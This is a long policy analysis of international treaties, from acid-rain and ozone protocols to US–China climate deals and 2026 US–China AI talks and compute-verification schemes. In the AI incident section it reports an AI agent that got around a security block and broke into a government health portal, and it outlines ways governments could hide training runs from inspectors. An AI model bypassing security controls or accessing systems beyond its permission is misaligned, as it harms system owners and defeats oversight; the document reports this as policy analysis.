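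The members met the target, but their emissions might have fallen anyway. France, for example, was replacing coal and oil with nuclear power for its own reasons. A country that already expects its emissions to fall loses nothing by signing, so the countries that sign will tend to meet their targets even if the treaty achieves nothing. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) tried to correct for this in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*. They found that the countries that ratified the protocol cut their emissions significantly, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

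Other economists have disagreed. In the 2007 version of *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, Aakvik and Tjøtta estimated that the protocol reduced emissions by about 3% a year, which would compound to 26% over ten years. In the published version, they allowed each country's emissions to follow a separate curved trend and found no significant effect.

Isaksen (2018) argued in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* that these trends had absorbed most of the protocol's real effect. Isaksen compared each member with a weighted mix of non-members whose emissions had followed a similar path before the treaty. By this method, members' sulphur emissions were 23% lower than expected after five years and 22% lower after ten.

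Isaksen, however, measured the protocol's effect from 1980, its base year, five years before it existed. Measured from 1987, when the protocol took effect, the estimate is small and statistically insignificant. Isaksen thinks countries began cutting early because they expected binding limits. But the whole gap opened between 1980 and 1985, before the protocol bound anyone, so the binding promise itself probably did little. The wider process that began in 1979 may have done more, unless the countries whose emissions were already falling were simply the most willing to join, which Isaksen acknowledges is possible.

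Isaksen also excluded the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Germany because the collapse of communism disrupted their economies so much. Excluding them is statistically sensible, but it means the most favourable estimate covers mostly Western countries. Since the United States never joined the sulphur protocol, there is no good evidence here that either superpower restrained itself because the other did.

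Governments built on the loose convention. In 1994 they agreed on a second sulphur protocol that set a different limit for each country, based partly on how much acid the affected soils and lakes could absorb. Britain and Poland, which had rejected the uniform 30% cut, signed this one.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a much stronger example of a treaty that changed what countries did. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Members first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, then decided to eliminate them. They have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty covers.

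The United States had an unusually strong reason to act. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion. Their benefits, mainly from preventing skin cancer, would be worth about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if other countries joined. If the Soviet Union had gained as much as the United States from a unilateral American cut, the United States would have refused to act alone only if w (the dislike of a rival's gains) exceeded about 0.98, compared with 0.25 in the emissions game. Even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, the threshold would have been about 0.85, so concern about relative gains would have been very unlikely to stop such a cut.

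Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 while many European producers carried on, and American companies feared that Congress would restrict them further, so they came to favour an international limit that would bind their competitors. Senators later raised the same worry about foreign competition against Kyoto, but in the case of CFCs it led companies to support a treaty.

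DuPont also expected to sell the replacements. It had said in 1986 that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and the treaty created that market. A company that makes both the old chemical and the new one has much less to lose from the switch than a coal company does from solar power.

From 1990, members banned imports of CFCs from non-members, and they later restricted exports and some products containing the gases. These penalties fell mostly on the non-members, which matters a lot between rivals. Suppose a state with a w of 0.9 breaks an agreement and loses trade worth 10. If its rival also loses 10, the cheater feels a loss of only 1 (10 − 0.9 × 10), because it takes satisfaction in the rival's loss. If the rival loses just 2, the cheater feels a loss of 8.2. A trade war that hurts both sides equally is therefore a poor way to deter a fierce rival.

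China and India didn't join the Montreal Protocol at first. Both expected their people to buy many more refrigerators, and they saw no reason to pay for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the rich members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, and it has since provided more than $4 billion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten more years to make the cuts, and the Soviet Union was allowed to count factories already under construction under its five-year plan toward its production baseline.

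The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts in CFC emissions mostly reflected what countries wanted to do anyway, since many had cut more by 1989 than the original Montreal Protocol required. This is plausible for the United States, which stood to gain a great deal even if it acted alone. It is a weaker explanation for China and India, which had planned to use more CFCs and changed course later, after other countries offered to pay.

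The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which members had agreed to stop making by 2010, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, where companies were using the gas to make foam. Foreign governments could detect this violation without inspecting Chinese factories. The Chinese government cracked down, and global emissions soon fell back.

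### Refrigerants and the Senate

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments agreed to phase down HFCs under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries must cut their use by 85% by 2036. China had to stop increasing its use in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. Scientists expect the amendment to prevent 0.3°C to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

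The US Senate approved the amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour, although China had nine more years than the United States to make its cuts. Supporters cited competition with China as a reason to join. American companies such as Honeywell and Chemours, a DuPont spin-off, sold newer refrigerants that warm the planet much less than HFCs. Members must stop trading HFCs with non-members from 2033, so if the United States stayed out, it risked losing export markets to Chinese manufacturers. An industry study predicted that joining would create 33,000 American manufacturing jobs.

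Senators were still unhappy about China's timetable. They voted 96 to 0 to attach a declaration that China was not a developing country and to tell the State Department to seek a change in its status. The declaration didn't alter China's obligations but, unlike the Byrd–Hagel resolution, it let senators object to the treaty's treatment of China without rejecting the treaty.

Joining also cost American companies very little, because Congress had already required the same 85% cut in a law that Trump signed in December 2020. Industry support might have been enough without any talk of China, but the amendment needed 64 of the 96 votes cast and would have failed if six Republican supporters had switched sides. Competition with China was therefore decisive if it persuaded at least six of them.

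### Joint climate promises, 2014 to 2016

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their climate targets together in Beijing in November 2014. Obama promised to cut American greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. Xi promised that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Mitch McConnell, who led the Senate Republicans, complained that the deal "requires the Chinese to do nothing at all for 16 years".

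McConnell exaggerated, since a country can't stop its emissions growing in 2030 without building different power plants well before then. But he was partly right, because Xi promised little more than some experts already expected. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had projected in 2011 that China's emissions would peak between about 2027 and 2033. The American target was more demanding, and the United States missed it. Its emissions were only about 20% below the 2005 level in 2024, while China's had stopped growing several years ahead of its deadline.

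The announcement probably affected the Paris Agreement more than it affected either country's emissions. Other governments could no longer assume that the two largest emitters would block a deal. Obama and Xi then formally joined the agreement together in September 2016, which helped it take effect on 4 November, four days before Trump was first elected. No country could give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement took effect, and leaving took another year. Trump's first withdrawal therefore lasted only from November 2020 until Biden rejoined in early 2021. If the agreement had taken effect later, the United States could have spent more of Trump's first term outside it, or it might have begun without the United States.

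### The oasis and the desert

Biden's climate envoy, John Kerry, wanted to keep climate talks separate from the two countries' disputes over trade, technology and human rights. When Kerry visited China in September 2021, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told him that this wouldn't work. Wang compared climate cooperation to an oasis and said that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too.

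Wang warned that the United States would have to improve the whole relationship if it wanted Chinese help on climate. This is issue linkage, which means making cooperation on one subject depend on concessions on another. Kerry replied that climate change was not a geopolitical weapon. He had reason to object, because emissions cuts benefit China too. But linkage can also make agreements possible. The Montreal Protocol linked CFC cuts to trade and payments, and without those links China might have stayed out.

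Despite the warning, China kept negotiating. In the Glasgow declaration that November, the two governments promised to work together on methane and to set up a working group on climate action in the 2020s. China also promised a national methane plan. The declaration surprised other delegates at that year's UN climate conference, and *War and US absence weigh on failed COP31 climate talks* (Nuttall, 2026) credits it with helping to save the summit.

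China carried out Wang's threat the following August, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, which Beijing considers part of China. Two days after she left, China suspended climate talks with the United States, along with several kinds of military and police cooperation. Kerry complained that China was punishing the whole world, particularly poor countries. The climate talks resumed after Biden met Xi in Bali in November 2022, but some military contacts took another year to resume.

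The suspension mainly hurt diplomacy. It delayed the working group, and China didn't publish its methane plan until November 2023. Even then, the plan had no overall target for reducing emissions. But China kept building clean energy. It installed more than twice as much solar capacity in 2023 as in 2022, because solar panels were cheap and its own companies made them. Chinese leaders could use the talks as leverage because their main climate policies didn't depend on them.

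This limits what linkage can achieve in either direction. China didn't change American policy on Taiwan by suspending the talks, and the United States probably couldn't have gotten China to cut emissions much faster just by staying away from Taiwan.

### Sunnylands and the lapse

In November 2023, the two governments issued the Sunnylands statement, named after the Californian estate where Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, had negotiated. The governments supported efforts to triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and expected renewables to bring "meaningful" cuts in their own power-station emissions. They also started the working group planned in Glasgow and agreed that their targets for 2035 would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases.

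This last promise was new, because China's earlier targets had mostly covered carbon dioxide. China kept it in September 2025, eight months after Trump ordered the second American withdrawal from Paris. Of everything in the joint statements, this promise is perhaps the most likely to have changed Chinese policy. But a few weeks after the statement, governments at the UN conference in Dubai encouraged every country to set such targets, and China might have set one in response even without an American deal.

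Climate cooperation between the US and China has largely lapsed since Trump returned to office in January 2025. None of their joint statements was a treaty, so he could drop them without anyone's approval. China has good reason to discount any future American promise, since each of the last four changes of president has reversed some part of US climate policy.

### American coal for China

By September 2026, the two governments had begun using fossil fuel trade to improve relations. After Xi's three-day visit to Washington, the White House said China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and in 2028, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *China’s ‘10 million tonnes’ US coal bet is about more than energy* (2026) reports that Beijing has not confirmed that amount.

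The purchases would barely affect China's coal use. China mined about 4.85 billion tonnes in 2025 and imported 490 million, so 10 million tonnes is 0.2% of its output and 2% of its imports. It is also less than China bought from the United States before the trade war. Enerdata's *China agrees to import at least 10 Mt of US coal* (2026) reports that these imports exceeded 12 million tonnes in 2024 and virtually stopped in early 2025. The new coal will probably replace coal from other countries or from Chinese mines, so global emissions may hardly change.

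The coal deal gives Trump a sale for American miners and gives China goodwill in tariff talks without opening a more sensitive part of its economy. Trump welcomed the sale, though he complains that China burns too much coal. Such a bargain is easy because the benefits are immediate and neither side has to trust the other for long. It is also an example of issue linkage, with coal as the concession. China offered climate cooperation in 2021 in the hope of better relations, and it apparently offered to buy coal in 2026 for the same reason.

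### A failed conference without Washington

The UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey (COP31), collapsed on 22 November 2026. The United States sent no official delegation for the second year in a row, according to CFi.CN's *美国继续缺席全球气候谈判* (2026). ABC News' *UN climate conference ends without its signature agreement* (2026) reports that the final draft of the main agreement didn't mention oil, gas or coal. The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the draft, while many developing countries were unhappy about the lack of money, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

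Some delegates blamed the American absence. They told Nuttall that an American government with a "constructive president" could bring countries such as China and Saudi Arabia into line, and that Europe can't. The United States has also been one of the largest sources of money for poorer countries. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, instead blame the European Union for threatening to walk out unless the text called for a move away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, which usually sides with developing countries, and many of those countries were willing to accept the weaker text.

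The American absence can't be the whole explanation, because governments reached an agreement without the United States at the 2025 conference in Brazil. That text didn't mention fossil fuels either, but that time the Europeans accepted it. An official delegation from the Trump administration would also probably have opposed any reference to phasing out oil and gas. Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, thought it better for this administration to stay away. The talks lacked an American government that wanted an agreement, and a delegation sent by Trump wouldn't have changed that.

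Delegates still adopted many smaller decisions. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries backed a target of getting 35% of the energy people use from electricity by 2035. Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, reports that American Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections, came to the summit to promise that the United States would rejoin the Paris Agreement "with humility". They can't keep that promise before Trump's term ends in January 2029 unless he changes his mind.

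UN climate conferences decide by consensus, which also made failure more likely because a few countries can block a text that nearly everyone else accepts. Under the Montreal Protocol, a qualified majority can tighten the limits on gases the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member. Members have always agreed without a vote, but a country that knows it could lose one has more reason to compromise.

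### Conditions that recur

The agreements that worked best required changes that countries could make fairly cheaply. Chemical companies had substitutes for CFCs and HFCs, and chipmakers could capture the gases they used in etching without making worse chips. Governments could also monitor CFCs from outside a rival's borders. Carbon dioxide is harder to trace because it comes from so many sources, including natural ones, although satellites can detect whether a coal plant is running.

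Cheap solar panels, batteries and electric cars are now closer to the kind of substitutes that helped negotiators reach the Montreal Protocol. But American companies expected to profit from those substitutes in 1987, while today China makes most of the world's clean-energy equipment. A deal to speed up the transition to clean energy could therefore benefit China more than the United States, which makes winning support in Washington harder than it was for the Montreal Protocol. Joint production or guaranteed orders for American factories might reduce that problem, but would make the equipment more expensive.

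Payments and penalties matter most when a country would otherwise gain by staying out of a treaty. The Montreal Protocol had both, and its members agreed on the trade restrictions together. The EU's border carbon charge has a similar purpose, but the EU imposed it alone. Many developing countries objected in Antalya that it was a unilateral trade measure. A penalty that outsiders regard as protectionism may still change their behaviour, but it is less likely to persuade them to join a treaty.

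Turning a promise between leaders into law also helps. Obama and Xi first agreed to work together on HFCs at the Sunnylands estate in June 2013. Their understanding concerned a few gases made by a limited number of companies, and by 2022 both countries had accepted binding limits backed by a trade ban. The statement from Kerry and Xie's 2023 meeting at the same estate covered whole economies and had no penalties, and American participation lasted 14 months.

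## US–China talks on AI

The American and Chinese governments have promised to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they have not agreed to limit what their companies or armed forces build.

### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks when they met near San Francisco the previous November. The officials discussed the risks of AI and how the world should govern it, but they issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry.

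In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, since neither government seems to have wanted to give that decision to a machine, but it is hard to check. If software recommends a launch and an officer has three minutes to agree, the officer is formally in control but may have little real choice.

The Geneva talks had no second round. Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, pointed out in a 2026 *Foreign Policy* article that the two governments then went two years without official talks, while accidents involving frontier AI became more common. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume the talks. A Chinese spokesman confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

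### The September texts

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the American side. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the coming talks as the first of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the two teams instead discussed AI during trade consultations. At a meeting in New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed a warning system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls, which were the most divisive subject and the area where China most wanted a concession.

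Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant parts of the White House and State Council texts.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
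| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

On 29 September, Trump ordered the American government to call all AI "super intelligence", so the term doesn't mean that the US–China dialogue is about AI that greatly surpasses humans. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's State Council kept to "AI". The difference is trivial in itself, but governments that disagree about whether they settled on a name may also find it hard to define a serious incident.

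The two texts are nearly identical in substance and commit the governments to very little. Both governments promised to exchange views, which they could do without changing any policy. Neither text, as quoted, defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

The leaders also wanted different things from the talks. In the White House meeting, Xi said that the two countries should each use their strengths "rather than guard against each other" and that people must keep control of AI, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). In Xinhua's account, Trump called for dialogue and cooperation because AI concerns the future of humanity. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xinhua's account omits this reluctance.

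China had long favoured broad international rules on AI, including ethical principles. Two days after the announcement, a foreign reporter suggested to the Chinese foreign ministry that the new arrangement looked more like the American approach, which focuses on safety and warnings. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, but that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. China gave up nothing by accepting the narrower arrangement, because it can still pursue broader rules through the UN.

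### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, warning that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump also told NBC that both leaders thought at least minimum guardrails were a good idea, though they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Since he said the same day that he wouldn't allow strong regulation, he presumably had something weak or voluntary in mind.

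The next day, Bessent told CNBC about a more specific result: Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, and does not mention the armed forces. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Human involvement could mean as little as an officer approving a list of a thousand targets in an hour, and each government could interpret "major" as it liked.

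It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Bessent had said in September that the talks would be in Shenzhen, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), and on 10 November he said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. The leaders discussed AI, but Xinhua's account of their meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the warning channel. On 24 November, a photo caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as due that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a meeting of officials or any results from one. They may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, or delayed the talks. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

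### Who answers, and what counts as an incident

Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that, as far as he understood, the warning channel was already running. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz adds that it isn't clear what kind of incident would justify using it.

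The commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, suggests that the governments had not settled these points privately either. People involved in the talks told the account that time had been short in September, so the two sides planned to work on specifics in November. The open questions included which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what would happen if it didn't report one. If officials didn't meet in November, these questions are probably still open.

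An incident that CCTV News describes shows why definitions matter. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for Australian medical data got around a security block, entered a government health portal and tried to write to its server. OpenAI apologized in late September. Under a narrow definition, the United States would have had no reason to warn China, because the victim was Australia, but under a broad one China would have wanted to know at once, since the same agent might have broken into Chinese systems.

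In the other case, which CNN reported in September, an American intelligence analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. The military was preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report. If the ship had been Chinese, a quick call to Beijing might have prevented a crisis, but the Pentagon would have had to admit its AI's failure to a rival.

People often compare the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The leaders who used that hotline knew when they were in a crisis. An AI incident is more likely to begin inside a company, and the government can't warn the other side until the company reports it. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but these reports go to the state's emergency office,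 not the federal government.

Crisis communications also depend on the other side answering. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused to take the American defense secretary's call. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, which suggests they know this is a problem.

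### What an agreement to slow AI would have to limit

A warning channel doesn't slow AI development. An agreement to slow it would have to limit compute, training runs or deployment, and countries could cheat on each limit in a different way.

| Limit | How inspectors could check it | How a government could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Compute: the number of advanced chips | Sales records, visits, satellite images of data centres and their power supply | Smuggle chips or spread them over many small sites |
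| Training runs: the number of calculations used to make a model | Records kept by the chips, with samples run again | Split a large run or disguise it as something else |
| Deployment: who may use a model, and for what | Tests of public models, samples of their answers | Use a model secretly in a laboratory or an army |

Compute is the easiest to count because chips are physical objects from a few factories. The FRONTIER Act sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run typically gets perhaps 40% of that, so a 10²⁶ run takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. With cooling, those chips would draw around 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites could find the building fairly easily. A government willing to wait just under ten months could hide the same run much better, because it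 would need only 10,000 chips and 14 megawatts, in a building that looks like any other data centre.

Existing chips are another difficulty, because a treaty would have to start with a count of the chips each country has, and China may not know its own total. Smugglers may have brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. If those chips were all as fast as an H200 and worked together, they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three weeks.

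In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that the snapshots matched the work the owner had declared. If 1% of a country's chips were doing forbidden work, inspectors who checked 300 chips would find at least one of these 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works only if the inspectors can choose from all the country's chips, including hidden ones.

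A limit on training compute would also need frequent revision. Researchers have estimated that better methods cut the compute a language model needs for a given ability to roughly a third each year. At that rate, after two years a fixed limit would allow models that once needed nine times as much compute. Training has also become harder to recognize. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the successes. To someone monitoring the chips, much of this looks the same as a model answering customers' questions.

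Inspectors could partly check deployment from abroad by signing up for a rival's public models and testing them. They would learn nothing about models that a company kept for its own research, which might be the most dangerous.

### Inspection and military secrets

In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals often fail to limit weapons even when both would be better off. Each side needs to see enough of the other's activity to detect cheating, but inspections thorough enough to do that may also reveal where the weapons are, how they work or how to destroy them. In the 1990s, for example, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

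To illustrate the trade-off with numbers, suppose an agreement is worth 5 to a state, and cheating gains it 3 if nobody notices but loses it 9 if inspectors catch it. The inspectors then have to catch at least a quarter of all cheating to deter it. Suppose also that inspections good enough to catch all cheating would expose secrets worth 10, and that less thorough ones would expose proportionately less. The state would accept inspections that caught up to half of all cheating, so a deal is possible with inspections that catch between a quarter and a half. If the secrets were worth 25, the state would accept inspections that caught at most a fifth, which is too few to deter cheating, so no deal would be possible even though both states wanted one.

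AI may well be difficult to inspect without exposing secrets. The same data centre can be used to run a commercial chatbot and to plan military operations, and a finished model is a file that an inspector with full access could copy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in 2023 that a technology is hardest to control when its military and civilian uses look alike and both the economy and the armed forces depend on it, which describes AI quite well.

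### Missile silos and anthrax

In 1972 American and Soviet negotiators got around the secrecy problem by limiting something they could count from space. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT I) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them, and neither let in inspectors. Satellite photographs could show that a silo existed without revealing much about the missile inside.

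Satellites also revealed a violation of a companion treaty on missile defence. In 1983 American analysts spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. For years the Soviet government denied breaking the treaty, then admitted it in 1989 and dismantled the radar.

But the two sides had chosen to limit launchers partly because they were visible, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands over the next decade. A limit on training runs could have a similar effect if companies responded by spending more on better methods or on giving finished models more computing time per question.

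The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, banned a class of weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. Satellites were little help, because a plant that grows anthrax can look like one that makes vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they began to understand the scale of the programme only when one of its leading scientists defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

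People who distrust treaties with rivals often cite this case. It is strong evidence that a government may cheat on a massive scale when nobody can check, but weaker evidence that the honest side loses power. President Richard Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, largely because nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. The Soviet programme was dangerous but didn't change the balance of power, whereas a secret lead in AI might.

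Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, objecting that inspectors could expose its biodefence work and its companies' secrets and would still miss cheaters. These objections match almost exactly the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Large AI data centres are as visible as missile silos, but what happens inside them is about as hard to identify as what is growing in a fermenter.

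### Checking chips without reading the secrets

Much recent research looks for ways to check one fact about a chip or model without revealing anything else. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six possible layers of verification for large-scale AI. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through protection for whistleblowers. The layers are largely independent, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tools don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to break them.

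Location checks are closer to practical use. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay a reply but not speed it up, although someone who extracted the chip's secret identification key could reply from a different machine. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software for such checks. The software would help detect smuggling, but it doesn't show what a chip is doing.

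China may not trust such a tool. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a "backdoor" or tracking function. Americans would presumably also distrust a Chinese device in their data centres. Both governments would probably need hardware that their own engineers could take apart, and designing it together would reveal something about each side's security.

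Researchers have also tested ways to check which model is running. An inspector can feed the same question to the declared model and compare the answers, but tiny rounding differences between chips can change the result even when nobody is cheating. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues developed a method that allows for these differences. Within 300 tokens, or pieces of words, it almost always detected when someone had replaced a model with a heavily compressed copy. The test involved cooperative researchers and known models, and someone would still have to make sure the inspector saw all of the chips' work.

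The United States already requires laboratory tests of H200 chips before export. These tests are a kind of inspection, but they confirm only how powerful the chips are at export. Nobody appears to have tested a complete verification system, from counting chips to checking what they compute, against a government determined to evade it.

### Narrow deals

Supporters of narrow deals want to begin with dangers that neither government can turn to its advantage. Xiao argues that dialogue can't end the strategic competition but can manage shared risks and build technical confidence. A good precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Neither had to give up any warheads. Bessent also expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, which would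 help each country protect itself whether or not the other was honest.

Both governments want to keep dangerous models from terrorists, but a ban on publishing models that could help someone make a biological weapon would affect Chinese companies more than American ones. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, while the leading American companies mostly sell access. Bessent has said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead, an argument that is unlikely to win Chinese support. A deal would be more attractive to Beijing if it also required American companies to protect their unreleased models from theft.

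Abiri thinks the warning system is a good start but works only after something has gone wrong. In an article for Caixin on 24 November, he suggested that the talks next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system. This seems a sensible middle course, since China already checks models before release, although mostly for the wrong dangers, and the United States has begun testing them informally.

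### A broad halt

People who want a halt think narrow deals would fail in the worst case. If a company lost control of a system that could improve itself, a warning might come too late, and tests before release wouldn't apply to a model used only internally. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. If both governments prefer a mutual pause, as in some of the models discussed earlier, the main obstacle is that neither can be confident the other has stopped.

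Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, drafted a treaty in November 2025 to prevent this. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The low monitoring threshold makes sense because 16 such chips would need about five years to reach the training limit. But satellites couldn't find a cluster that small, so the treaty would depend on tracking nearly every advanced chip in the world. Governments would have to accept far more intrusion than they did under missile treaties. They might do so after a disaster, or if they became convinced that one was close. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he is far from convinced.

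### Does talking buy China time?

Sceptics think China would use negotiations to catch up. China could ask for looser chip controls in return for cooperation, and Xi's remark about not guarding against each other can be read as a hint of this. China could also sign an agreement and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

A pause could help China even if China complied with it. Suppose both countries stopped training larger models but kept making chips, and China doubled its compute while American compute stayed the same. Under Alexander's assumption that a tenfold compute advantage is worth 24 months, the American lead would shrink by about seven months. American compute would probably grow too, and Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. But a negotiator who took the risk seriously would insist on limiting compute as well as training, or on a short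 pause that both sides had to renew.

The objection is much weaker against the talks held so far, because talking gives China time only if the United States slows down meanwhile, and it hasn't. The Commerce Department tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump has refused to restrain American companies for the sake of an agreement. The more realistic danger is that Washington might delay a chip rule to avoid spoiling a summit, or that both governments might treat an untested warning channel as a substitute for domestic safety rules. China could also suspend the talks over Taiwan, as it did with the climate talks in 2022. In Shenzhen, Xi warned Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan if he wanted to avoid major swings in the relationship.
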